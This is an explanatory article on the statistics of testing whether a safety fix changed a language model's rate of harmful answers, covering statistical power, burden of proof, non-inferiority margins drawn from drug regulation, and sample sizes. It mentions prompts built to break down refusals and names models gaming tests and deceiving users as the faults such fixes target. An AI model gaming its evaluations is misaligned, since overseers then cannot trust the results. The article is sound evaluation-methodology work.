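# False positives and false negatives in judging whether a safety fix changed an AI model's behaviour

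## What does it mean to say that a safety fix changed a model's behaviour?

A safety fix, also called an "intervention" or "mitigation", is a change meant to make an AI model less likely to do harm. Developers may train the model further, try to erase dangerous knowledge from it ("unlearning"), filter its inputs or outputs, or rewrite its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation starts. Most of these models are large language models, which generate text in reply to a prompt. The faults developers want to remove include deceiving users, helping with dangerous requests and gaming tests.

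To judge whether a fix worked, the developer sends a set of test prompts to the model with and without the fix and compares the number of bad answers. The conclusion can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is concluding that behaviour changed when it did not, so that the developer credits a fix that did nothing. A false negative is failing to conclude that behaviour changed when it did. Even careful and honest testing can produce either error, because the counts also vary for reasons unrelated to the fix.

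Suppose a model complies with 1% of harmful requests, and a fix may halve this to 0.5%. The developer tries 520 requests on each version, the number in AdvBench, a widely used public list of harmful requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same figures. The original model should give about 5 harmful answers and the fixed version 2 or 3, so judging whether the fix worked depends on a difference of two or three answers out of 1,040.

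### Why one before-and-after comparison settles little

A language model builds its answer piece by piece, usually picking each piece at random from a weighted list of candidates, so it can refuse a request once and help with the same request the next time. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* that a difference between two single outputs could come entirely from this randomness. The tester therefore needs to compare the distribution of the model's answers before and after the fix.

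Refusals vary enough between runs to matter. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful prompts to four small and medium-sized models, 20 times each, with different random seeds and temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts changed verdict at least once between refusal, partial help and full compliance. Even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next piece of text and would be expected to give identical answers, 5% to 12% of the prompts changed verdict. Larsen attributes this to tiny arithmetic differences in the graphics processors and to inconsistent grading.

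Averaging over many prompts removes much of this variation, but not all of it. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) re-ran seven unchanged models on 472 harmful requests, shuffling only the order of the prompts, and found that the share of harmful answers moved by up to 2.75 percentage points. Some of the tests used prompts designed to break down refusals, and one model complied with nearly half of those. Rates near 50% vary more than rates near zero, so the 2.75-point figure does not apply directly to a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time. But the change to be detected in that model is only half a percentage point, so a much smaller variation could still hide it.

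Chance alone can mislead in the running example. If the fix did nothing, both versions comply with 1% of requests, and each answer is an independent draw, the "fixed" version still gives fewer harmful answers in about 44% of comparisons. If the fix instead halved the rate, the fixed version still gives at least as many harmful answers as the old one in more than one comparison in five.

The prompts are also a sample. The 520 requests stand in for the requests that people will make once the model is in use. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes "prediction noise", the variation between a model's answers to the same question, from "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions. Repeating the same test shows how large the prediction noise is, but not the data noise. NIST, the US standards institute, makes a related distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox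 with Statistical Models* (2026). Its "benchmark accuracy" concerns a fixed set of questions, while "generalized accuracy", according to a summary by the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, concerns a broader population of similar questions.

Testing both versions on the same prompts cancels out much of the data noise, because a prompt that is difficult for one version is usually difficult for the other. It does not help with prompts that are near-copies of each other. Kaur notes that benchmark authors write many prompts from a modest number of templates, so a model that is fooled by one wording is likely to be fooled by similar ones. A list of 520 such prompts therefore provides less information than 520 unrelated prompts.

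A grader then decides which answers are harmful. The grader may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model, and graders disagree. Larsen had two language models label the same answers, and they agreed on 89.1% of them. Corrected for chance agreement, their score was 0.62, where 1 is perfect. In the experiments of Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, an automated grader put one rise in harmful answers at 18.4 points, and human annotators put it at 13.6. Even a small error rate can distort the count when the behaviour is rare. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers adds about 5 false alarms per 520 answers, as many as the unfixed model's real failures.

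According to Kaur, a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how the tester tries to draw out harm, the scoring rule, the threat under study and the sampling procedure. Changing any of these changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. A fair comparison therefore needs a baseline, which is the same model without the fix, tested in the same way. A figure from last year's report is not a valid baseline if it came from other prompts or another grader.

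### How a statistical test reaches a verdict

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the tester rejects only if the data are strong enough evidence against it. For a safety fix, the null hypothesis is usually that the fix changed nothing. The tester then calculates the p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true.

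Suppose the developer counts 5 harmful answers without the fix and 3 with it, which is close to what a real halving should produce. If the fix did nothing, each of the 8 harmful answers was equally likely to come from either version, like 8 tosses of a coin. Eight tosses give five or more heads about 36% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the fix worked.

Before running the test, the tester sets a significance level, or alpha, commonly 5%. This is the highest probability the test allows of wrongly rejecting a true null hypothesis. If the p-value falls below alpha, the tester rejects the null hypothesis and calls the result statistically significant. When the null hypothesis is that the fix changed nothing, statisticians call a false positive a type I error and a false negative a type II error.

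Alpha controls only false positives. The risk of a false negative depends on the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a change of a stated size when that change is real. For a drop from 1% to 0.5% on 520 prompts, Kaur estimates a power of about 23%, so a developer running this test would miss a real drop of that size more than three-quarters of the time. Power increases with the number of prompts and decreases with a stricter alpha.

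A confidence interval gives more information than a yes-or-no verdict. A 95% interval is a range of true rates that fit the data, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. Five harmful answers out of 520 give an interval from roughly 0.3% to 2.2%, and three give one from roughly 0.1% to 1.7%. These results are consistent both with a fix that did nothing and with one that removed most of the harmful answers.

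A result that falls short of statistical significance does not prove that nothing changed. According to *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), the two methods being compared may be equivalent, or the test may be too weak to tell them apart. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses the label "no difference detected" only for such inconclusive results and treats the finding that two methods are alike as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

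*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both dangers. The researchers tested whether a model that trains on its own answers becomes less likely to refuse harmful requests. They gave the model 50 requests, four times each, before and after the training, and ran the whole comparison three times on the same stored copies. The refusal rate fell by 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points in the three runs, and only the 11.5-point fall was statistically significant. A team that ran the comparison only once could have reported either that self-training erodes safety or that it does not, depending on which of these results it got. Xu and colleagues conclude only that any change is smaller than about eleven points, which could still be large enough to matter in practice.

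### Three claims that often run together

"The fix worked" can mean that the bad behaviour decreased, that it is now at an acceptable level, or that it decreased and nothing else got worse. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

Saying that a model's harm rate fell compares two versions of the model, while saying that the rate is acceptably low compares one version with a limit. If the limit is 0.1%, a fix that takes the rate from 1% to 0.5% has worked, but the rate is still five times the limit. A model that started at 0.05% is within the limit even if the fix did nothing. The two claims also need different evidence. Kaur observes that a test may be too small to detect a difference between two models yet large enough to put a useful upper bound on the harm rate of one. Finding no harmful answers in 520 would support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate on such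 prompts is at most 0.57%, but it would not show what the fix contributed.

The claim that "nothing else got worse" covers everything the developer did not set out to change. A fix meant to stop a model from answering dangerous requests may also make it refuse harmless ones, get worse at arithmetic, or cause a different kind of harm. The developer can check only some of this, and a good result on one measure gives no assurance about another. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found an example in a change made for speed. Some models pass each piece of text through a few of many specialised subnetworks, and operators can make them faster by using fewer. Operators usually check such a change on accuracy, which fell by less than two points in these tests. But when the prompt told the models not to refuse, one model's rate of harmful answers rose from 46.6% to 65.0%. Six of the nine models tested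 showed no significant rise, so an operator could not have predicted the result from the method alone. A model's average score can also rise while its score on one task, language or group of customers falls, as Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) note in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*.

The table shows the two errors for each claim. The entries for "nothing else got worse" apply when the developer follows the common practice of looking for a worsening and accepting the claim if they find none.

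| Claim | False positive | False negative | Error that leaves people exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bad behaviour fell | Crediting a fix that did nothing | Missing a real improvement | False positive |
| It is now below an acceptable level | Declaring the model acceptable when its true rate is over the limit ("false certification") | Failing to clear a model that is within the limit | False positive |
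| Nothing else got worse, tested by looking for a change | Reporting a side effect that does not exist | Missing a real side effect | False negative |

A false positive is the more dangerous error when a developer tests for improvement, but a false negative is more dangerous when they test for damage. Noise usually leaves a claimed improvement unproven, but it also hides damage, so a poor test for damage is easier to pass than a good one. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a new model is truly worse by 0.20 on some score, the developer will tolerate a loss of 0.05, and the typical measurement error is 0.10. If the developer releases the model unless the test detects excessive harm, it gets through about 56% of the time. Requiring evidence that the loss is within the tolerance reduces that to less than 0.1%.

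What counts as a false positive or a false negative also depends on what the test is looking for, so sources can label the same outcome differently. Kaur asks whether a model is dangerous, and so counts the release of an unsafe model as a false negative. A developer who asks whether the model is acceptable would call the same release a false positive.

### What each error costs

A developer who wrongly credits a fix stops looking for one that works. The developer then releases the model believing that it complies with 0.5% of harmful requests, when the true rate is still 1%. Over a million harmful requests, the model would give 10,000 harmful answers instead of the 5,000 the developer planned for. Other safeguards, such as monitoring or limits on who may use the model, may be too weak because the developer chose them based on the lower rate.

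Missing a real effect also harms people. If the developer discards a fix that works and releases the model without it, the same million requests produce 5,000 harmful answers that the fix would have prevented. The "exposed" column of the table shows which error gives false reassurance, but the other error can do harm too. If the developer holds the model back instead, people have to wait for a useful system that was safe enough to release. Kaur weighs these two losses, releasing an unsafe model and delaying a release needlessly, and how far one outweighs the other depends on the harm in question.

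A false alarm about side effects can bring the original danger back. If a developer mistakes noise for a loss of accuracy and withdraws a fix that worked, the model will again answer requests that it should refuse.

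## Must the developer prove safety, or must the critic prove harm?

Suppose a developer updates a model to make it faster and wants to know whether the update also made it more dangerous. The developer sends 520 harmful requests to each of the old and new versions, and each version gives 5 harmful answers. The developer can truthfully report that the test found no increase in harm, but a critic would also be right to reply that the harm rate may have doubled. If the true rate had risen from 1% to 2%, the new version would still give no more harmful answers than the old one in about one in nine such tests.

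The burden of proof falls on the side that has to reject the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that the update did no unacceptable harm, the update goes ahead unless the critic can show that it did. If the null hypothesis is that the update did cause such harm, the old model stays until the developer can show otherwise. Weak evidence is not enough to reject the null hypothesis, so it favours the side whose position is the null.

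### Three rules for releasing an update

Zhang and colleagues compare three rules for deciding on a release. Each rule starts from D̂, the measured change in a score where higher is better. The developer chooses a margin ε in advance, the largest acceptable loss. The standard error σ is the typical size of the measurement error, and z is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level.

The point-estimate rule permits release if the measured loss is within the margin, with no allowance for error. The no-detected-harm rule adds an allowance for error in the new model's favour, so it blocks release only if even the smallest loss in the resulting range exceeds the margin. The non-inferiority rule applies the same allowance against the new model, so it permits release only if even the largest loss in the range is within the margin.

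In their earlier example, with a true loss of 0.20, a margin of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.10, the allowance is 1.645 × 0.10, or about 0.165. Under the no-detected-harm rule, the model passes if its measured change is no worse than −0.215. Its true change is −0.20, so a perfectly accurate measurement would let it through, and the probability of release is 0.558. Under the non-inferiority rule, the model passes only if it scores at least 0.115 better than the old one. That would require a measurement error of more than three standard errors, which has a probability of about 0.0008.

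The table extends the calculation to other standard errors, and to a model that did not change at all.

| Rule | Release if | Harmful model, σ = 0.05 | Harmful model, σ = 0.10 | Harmful model, σ = 0.20 | Unchanged model, σ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | D̂ ≥ −ε | 0.1% | 6.7% | 22.7% | 69% |
| No detected harm | D̂ + zσ ≥ −ε | 8.8% | 55.8% | 81.5% | 98% |
| Non-inferiority | D̂ − zσ ≥ −ε | under 0.001% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 13% |

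Noise makes the no-detected-harm rule easier to pass because the allowance grows with the standard error. As the test gets worse, the harmful model's chance of release approaches 95%, so a developer could get a bad model through by testing less. Under the non-inferiority rule, the same model's chance never exceeds 5%, however poor the measurement, and a developer with a good model has a reason to test more. The drawback, shown in the last column, is that with this much noise a model exactly as good as the old one would pass only about one time in eight.

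### When the model has to pass on many measures

A developer usually cares about more than one score. Zhang and colleagues use the word "slice" for a category fixed in advance, such as a language, a task or a group of customers. They simulated an update that had to be acceptable on all 32 slices. Each slice had 512 test examples, and the new model scored either 0.2 better or 0.2 worse than the old one on each example. The margin, or largest acceptable average loss, was 0.02. The update gained 0.08 on average in 31 slices but lost 0.022 on average in the other, which made it unacceptable.

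The no-detected-harm rule released this update in 99.7% of 20,000 trials, the point-estimate rule in 41%, and an exact non-inferiority test in 2.6%. The exact test calculates its probabilities directly instead of relying on the normal approximation.

The loss exceeded the margin by only 0.002, about a quarter of the standard error, and no test of this size could reliably detect so small an excess. The 99.7% is therefore not an estimate of how often seriously harmful models would be released. The simulation does show that the no-detected-harm rule puts no useful limit on harmful releases, while the non-inferiority rule keeps them below its 5% target even in a borderline case.

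The number of slices also affected the result. With one slice, the no-detected-harm rule released the harmful update 92.7% of the time. Testers who check 32 slices for harm usually make each test stricter, because otherwise chance alone would often produce a false alarm in at least one. Zhang and colleagues did this by dividing the 5% significance level by 32. But stricter tests also miss more real harm, so the correction made the rule more likely to release a harmful update.

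The non-inferiority rule needs no correction of this kind. An unacceptable update exceeds the margin in at least one slice, and the chance that it passes the test in that slice by mistake is at most 5%. Adding slices adds tests that the update must pass, so it cannot raise the chance of a wrongful release. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. The 5% limit applies to a single candidate chosen before the final test, and it fails if the developer tries many candidates on the same data and releases whichever one passes.

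Extra slices make it harder for a good update to pass. Zhang and colleagues also simulated an update that was 0.01 better in every slice. With 512 examples per slice, the update passed the non-inferiority rule 96% of the time with one slice, 69% with eight, and 24% with 32. Even if a good update is very likely to pass each test, it will often fail at least one of 32. When the simulation used 2,048 examples per slice, the update passed in every trial.

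### When the strict rule blocks everything

Zhang and colleagues then tried the strict rule on real models, small neural networks that recognise handwritten digits. They trained a network, trained it further, and searched for a blend of the old and new versions that did well on development data. The blend passed only if tests on separate data showed that it was no more than 3 percentage points less accurate than the old network on any of the ten digits. They did this ten times, five with further training on only five of the digits and five with further training on all ten. Every attempt failed, and the procedure returned the old network each time.

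Some of these blends were probably improvements. In the runs that used all ten digits, one type of blend averaged 95.7% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for the old network. But the final test had only 35 to 37 examples of each digit. Under Zhang and colleagues' method, a blend would have had to measure about 38 points better than the old network to pass, which is impossible when the old network is already right more than 90% of the time. They calculate that even a blend with no measured loss would have needed about 6,658 examples of each digit to pass.

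That figure is partly due to their method, which assumes only that the scores stay within a fixed range. If the two networks disagreed on one example in twenty, the ordinary normal approximation would require only about 150 examples of each digit, though without the same guarantee for small samples. The experiment therefore shows that a developer who adopts the strict rule without planning for enough data has in effect decided to keep the old model, not that non-inferiority tests are impractical. Zhang and colleagues say they have not established whether anyone could certify a language-model update on a realistic testing budget.

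### Where the margin comes from

A non-inferiority test is only as demanding as its margin, and choosing the margin takes more than statistics. Drug regulators have long dealt with this problem. A new drug normally has to beat a placebo, but withholding an effective treatment from seriously ill patients would be unethical, so companies sometimes compare the new drug with an existing one instead. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) takes as its null hypothesis that the new drug is worse than the old one by at least the margin. The guidance covers effectiveness and gives no advice on using such trials to assess safety, but its reasoning about margins applies more widely.

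The FDA distinguishes two margins. M1 is the whole benefit of the existing drug over a placebo, so a new drug that loses less than this still does some good. M2 is the largest loss doctors would accept, and it can't exceed M1. The guidance illustrates both with reteplase, a heart attack treatment that the company tested against an older drug, streptokinase. Earlier trials had shown that streptokinase lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence bound of 2.1. The FDA used the more cautious 2.1 as M1 and decided that a new drug should keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The trial ruled out a death rate that much higher than streptokinase's, and the FDA approved reteplase.

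A developer could use the same method to check that an update has not undone an earlier safety fix. Suppose the fix cut the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. A margin of 0.5 percentage points would allow the update to erase the whole gain, so a developer who wanted to keep at least half of it would choose 0.25 points. But M1, the benefit used to set the margin, has to come from the lower end of the confidence interval for the fix's effect. If the only evidence is 5 harmful answers in 520 without the fix and 3 in 520 with it, the lower end is below zero, so the developer has no proven benefit from which to derive a margin.

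Some claims need a margin on both sides. A generic drug, for example, should deliver neither much less nor much more of the active ingredient than the original. *General Guidances*, which sets out the method of the FDA's Division of Bioequivalence, describes standard testing of a null hypothesis as "not appropriate to assess bioequivalence". The division instead uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out delivering too little and the other to rule out delivering too much. Under the FDA's *Guidance for Industry* (2001), the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between the two drugs should usually fall between 80% and 125%. A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, so each test has a significance level of 5%.

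The FDA replaced that document in May 2026 with *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026). RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reported that the 2022 draft of the new version required drugs for which small differences in dose can be dangerous to meet both the usual limits and a limit scaled to the original drug's own variability. A developer who claims that a fix left a model's refusals of borderline requests unchanged would also need a two-sided test, because the model could have become too permissive or too cautious.

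### How a margin can let damage through

A developer who sees the results before choosing the margin can pick one that the model passes. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft that was open for comment until May 2026, strongly discourages setting or changing a margin afterwards, because it is hard to show convincingly that the data did not influence the choice.

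A developer who sets the margin in advance can still pick one to suit the testing budget. In the example that opened this section, a margin of 1.5 percentage points would let the update pass a test of 520 requests per version, but it would also allow the harm rate to rise from 1% to 2.5%. The European Medicines Agency says that when a feasible trial cannot rule out a meaningful loss, the company should admit this rather than define "an arbitrary achievable margin". Zhang and colleagues advise developers to base the margin on what a loss would mean in use, not on how uncertain the measurements are.

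Requiring an update to keep only a fixed share of an earlier benefit can also be too lenient. The agency warns that a large benefit does not make a large loss acceptable. If a safety fix had cut harmful answers from 20% to 1%, a rule that preserved half the gain would let a later update raise the rate to 10.5%.

A model can also pass a non-inferiority test when the data show that it is worse. The FDA describes a case where the confidence interval lies entirely on the side of inferiority but within the margin, so the new drug is significantly worse than the old one and still meets the standard. "Non-inferior" therefore means "not worse by more than the margin", and readers of the claim need to know the margin.

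Poor testing can help a bad model pass even when the developer has the burden of proof. Using too few examples makes the test harder to pass because it widens the confidence interval. But a test that is bad at detecting differences makes the two versions of the model look alike. The FDA warns that sloppy clinical trials can produce a false finding of non-inferiority for this reason. A developer who tested only requests so easy to refuse that both versions refused all of them would find no difference, however much the update had weakened the model's refusals of other requests.

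Small losses can also add up over several updates, a problem drug researchers call "bio-creep". In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this with diagnostic software measured on sensitivity (how many sick patients it identifies) and specificity (how many healthy patients it clears), with a margin of 0.05 on each. Every update made one measure worse by 0.025 and the other better by 0.0125, alternating which one got worse. Each update could pass as a reasonable trade, but every two updates left both measures 0.0125 lower. When the approval rule compared each update only with the last approved version, the software ended up significantly worse on both measures than at the start.

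Feng and colleagues prevented the decline by requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version. Comparing only with the original version worked badly in another simulation, in which the software first improved and then alternated between decline and improvement. Once the software was well above its starting point, an update could lose much of that progress and still pass. In that simulation, comparing with the last approved version gave the best average performance, because it let good updates through more easily. A developer who frequently updates a model must therefore choose between some risk of gradual decline and slower improvement. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead setting a limit on the total loss allowed across all updates and deducting from it with each release.

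### The case for each burden

The main argument for making the developer prove safety is that the developer controls the testing. It decides how many examples to run, has full access to the model and gains from releasing it. If the critic has to prove harm, the developer benefits from not looking very hard, whereas having to prove safety makes too little data a problem for the developer, who can collect more. The FDA also cites the consequences of a mistake. Too large a margin could lead it to approve a drug that does not work, so it tends to be conservative about both the margin and the statistics.

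The argument against requiring proof of safety is that such proof is expensive and never complete. A developer can test only a limited number of behaviours, and with too little data the strict rule rejects good and bad updates alike, as it did with the digit networks. If most updates are harmless, most of those it blocks will be too. Requiring proof also gives power to whoever sets the margin. EFSPI (2025), a European federation of drug-industry statisticians, objected to the M2 margin in its comments on the FDA's 2010 draft guidance. It said that the choice of M2 is subjective and that people probably often understand it poorly. It proposed requiring a drug to meet only M1, which is enough to show that the drug is better than a placebo.

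EFSPI's proposal would keep the burden of proof on the company but make it lighter. The FDA kept M2 in its final guidance, reasoning that patients with a serious illness should not lose most of the benefit of an existing treatment. M2 depends on judgment, but so does using M1 alone, because that means accepting the loss of nearly all of that benefit.

Regulators had a similar dispute over whether new diabetes drugs might damage the heart. BioCentury's *Diabetes safety test* (2008) described two camps. Safety advocates wanted trials of heart attacks and similar outcomes before approval, while others thought a drug that controlled blood sugar should be approved unless there were signs of harm. The FDA chose a compromise in *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008). Before approval, the company had to show that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio was below 1.8, which ruled out an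 80% increase in cardiovascular risk. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company would generally have to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

The FDA said that a best estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end was below the limit of 1.8. In 2020 it proposed dropping the requirement that companies rule out a set level of cardiovascular risk for every new diabetes drug, explaining that they had by then shown that the new drugs carried no excess cardiovascular risk (FDA, 2020). Supporters of a strict burden can say that it gave millions of patients reassurance they would not otherwise have had, while critics can say that companies spent years ruling out a danger that was not there. Nobody could have known this without the trials, but the outcome supports relaxing a burden once enough evidence has accumulated.

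### When the update is itself a safety fix

A strict burden of proof can also keep a dangerous model in use. Suppose an update halves the rate of harmful answers, but the developer must show that it does not reduce quality on any of 32 slices. In the simulation with 512 examples per slice, an update that was slightly better on every slice failed this test about three times in four. Each failure would leave people using the old model, with its known fault. The procedure of Zhang and colleagues treats the old model as acceptable by definition, because it cannot be worse than itself. That is reasonable if the old model is safe enough, but not if the developer is trying to replace it because it is dangerous.

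One answer is to let a proven gain in safety justify a larger loss elsewhere. The FDA accepts that a larger non-inferiority margin (M2) may be reasonable for a drug with a proven important advantage, such as better safety. The European Medicines Agency is stricter and does not let a company widen the margin at the planning stage because of an expected advantage. It will, however, weigh a demonstrated advantage against a modest loss when it makes its final decision, and it recommends that the company state the expected advantage in advance and test for it. A model developer would likewise have to prove that harmful answers fell before asking anyone to accept, say, a two-point loss of accuracy. Otherwise, a developer could get an easier test by calling any update a safety fix.

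Another answer is to release the fix on weaker evidence and require stronger evidence later, as the FDA did with diabetes drugs. This makes sense when the old model is doing harm now and the developer can withdraw the new one if it turns out to be worse. It is much riskier when the fix could cause severe harm that the developer could not reverse, because that harm might happen before the later test is finished.

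## How much testing does it take to see a change in rare behaviour?

A developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have a good chance of detecting that a fix halved the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. It takes this many because measured rates differ from true rates by chance. AdvBench has 520 prompts, about a seventh of the number needed.

### The sample size for comparing two rates

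Suppose the unfixed model gives a harmful answer with probability p₁ and the fixed model with probability p₂, and each model answers n unrelated prompts. The difference between the two measured rates then has a standard error of

√{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}.

A one-sided test at the 5% level calls a fall significant if the measured fall is at least 1.645 standard errors. But the measured fall comes out smaller than the true one about half the time, so a true fall of exactly 1.645 standard errors would give the test a power of only 50%. For 80% power, the true fall has to be 0.842 standard errors larger, or about 2.486 in all. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.486 standard errors and solving for n gives

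n = 2.486² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

In the running example, the bracketed term is 0.014875 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so n is 3,679 prompts for each model, which matches Kaur's figure. A two-sided test, which can also detect a rise, uses 1.960 instead of 1.645 and requires 4,670 prompts for each model.

A test with 80% power still has a one-in-five chance of missing a real halving of the rate. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a paper on how much AI models help people do harm, recommends at least 95% power because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. In the running example, 95% power would take about 6,440 prompts per model with a one-sided test.

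The table applies the same formula to other rates and other reductions, with 80% power and a one-sided 5% level.

| True reduction | Starting rate 8% | Starting rate 1% | Starting rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a quarter | 2,010 | about 17,200 | about 173,000 |
| By half | 433 | 3,679 | about 37,100 |
| By nine-tenths | 98 | 832 | about 8,400 |

To detect a halving, the developer needs enough prompts for the unfixed model to give about 35 to 37 harmful answers, whatever the starting rate, so rarer behaviour takes more prompts. The entries for a nine-tenths reduction are somewhat optimistic, because the normal approximation behind the formula works poorly when the fixed model gives only one harmful answer or none.

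The developer also has to guess the starting rate before planning the test. If a first run gives five harmful answers in 520, the confidence interval for the rate is roughly 0.3% to 2.2%. Detecting a halving could take about 1,700 prompts per model if the true rate is at the top of that range, or about 12,300 if it is at the bottom. A cautious developer would plan for the lower rate, or run a larger pilot first.

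### What existing test suites can detect

Kaur simulated 8,000 comparisons for each of eight widely used test suites to calculate their power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%. Power was well below 80% for all eight, ranging from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for a version of SafetyBench with 2,100. HarmBench, with 400 prompts, reached 18.7%, and AdvBench reached 22.6%.

These percentages reflect the size of each suite, not how it performed on real models. Kaur assumed the same harm rates for all eight because published estimates for the most advanced models are sparse. The suites also measure different things. The 250 XSTest prompts are harmless requests used to check whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. Half of the suites would have adequate power if the starting rate were 8% instead of 1%, so the audit supports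 a claim about rare behaviour but not a general claim that the suites are too small.

Even 22.6% may overstate the chance of detection when failures are very rare. Kaur's simulation used a test based on the normal approximation, which can exceed the 5% limit on false positives when there are few failures. The coin-toss test from the first section stays within that limit, but with 520 prompts per model it would detect the halving only about 13% of the time.

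### Why a weak test exaggerates

When a small test finds a significant improvement, the measured improvement is usually too large. With 520 prompts per model, the standard error of the difference is about 0.53 percentage points. Under the normal approximation, the measured fall in the failure rate must therefore be at least 0.88 points to be significant, although the true fall is only 0.5. The significant results average about 1.2 points, which is more than twice the true fall and more than the 1-point fall that would come from eliminating every failure. Such a result requires the unfixed model to fail more often than usual by chance, and the fixed model less often.

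The coin-toss test gives a similar threshold. The smallest significant difference is five harmful answers without the fix and none with it, a fall of 0.96 percentage points. If the fixed model gives one harmful answer, the unfixed model has to give at least seven for the difference to be significant.

Jarmak (2026) explains in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that an underpowered study misses most real effects, and that those it does detect tend to look larger than they are. For example, in a single run of five programming tasks, one set-up of a coding tool scored 0.054 higher than another, and one task accounted for the whole lead. When Jarmak ran each set-up three more times, the lead fell to 0.0035, and the difference on that task disappeared. Jarmak had not claimed that the first result was significant, but a developer who relied on that run alone would have overestimated the difference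 between the set-ups.

An exaggerated result can also make the next test too small. Suppose the developer believes that the fix removed nine-tenths of the harmful answers and plans a follow-up with 832 prompts per model, expecting 80% power. If the fix really removed half, the power is only about 32%. The follow-up will probably find no significant difference, and the developer may conclude that the fix has stopped working, even though its effect was always smaller than the first result suggested.

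### Putting a limit on the rate that remains

Sometimes the developer only has to show that the fixed model's harm rate is low enough. This takes less data than measuring a fall, because only one model's rate has to be estimated. Suppose the unfixed model gives 3 harmful answers in 520 and the fixed model gives none in the same number. If the fix had no effect, there would be a one in eight chance that all three harmful answers came from the unfixed model, so the fall is not statistically significant. The developer can still put an upper limit on the fixed model's rate.

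This limit is the highest true harm rate at which a result with no harmful answers is still plausible. A model with harm rate p gets through n independent prompts without a harmful answer with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability is 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 520 prompts with no harmful answers, the bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives a quick approximation. This is the "rule of three", which Kaur traces to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With no harmful answers in 2,100 prompts, the bound falls to 0.14%. One harmful answer in 520 raises it to about 0.91%, and two raise it to 1.21%.

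By the same formula, an unacceptable model can easily pass. If a developer requires a harm rate below 0.1% and accepts any model that answers all the prompts safely, a model with a harm rate of 0.1% will pass a 520-prompt test 59.4% of the time. It will pass another suite, the 313-prompt StrongREJECT, 73.1% of the time. Kaur calculates that reducing this risk of false certification to 5% would take 2,995 prompts, and reducing it to 1% about 4,600. For a model with a harm rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough to reduce the risk to 5%.

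How much a clean result should reassure the developer therefore depends on which rates are being compared. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. If it is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a model with either rate would often produce a clean run, so the result favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1. How strongly the evidence ought to favour the lower rate depends on how much harm each of the two errors would do.

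### Stopping early

The developer can use fewer prompts by checking the evidence after every answer. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper listed on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose a way to do this when showing that a model's success rate at a dangerous task is below a limit. They use the sequential probability ratio test, which compares how likely the results so far would be under an acceptable rate and under an unacceptable one. The tester stops once the results strongly favour one of the two rates. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi claim that this gives the same guarantees as a fixed-size test with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

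Suppose a 0.1% rate of harmful answers is acceptable, a 1% rate is not, and the developer allows a 5% chance of error in each direction. The developer accepts the model once the results are 19 times as likely under 0.1% as under 1%. With no harmful answers, that happens after 326 prompts. Each harmful answer cancels the evidence from about 254 safe ones, and two early harmful answers are enough to reject the model. If the true rate is 0.1%, the test will use about 400 prompts on average, compared with about 630 for a fixed-size test with similar error rates.

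The saving is not guaranteed in any one test. In this example, about seven in ten tests of the acceptable model would end after 326 prompts, but most of the others would need about 580 or more. A model whose true rate lies between the two limits can also take a long time to classify. The developer has to choose the limits and the stopping rule in advance, because repeatedly checking an ordinary test until the desired result appears raises the risk of error.

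Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their methods to published results. They report that several widely cited evaluations found no dangerous capability but had too little statistical power to support the limits implied by their policy claims.

### Comparing the versions prompt by prompt

The formula for two rates assumes that the two versions' results are independent. If both versions answer the same prompts, the developer can do better by comparing their results on each prompt. Only the prompts on which one version refuses and the other complies help show which version is safer.

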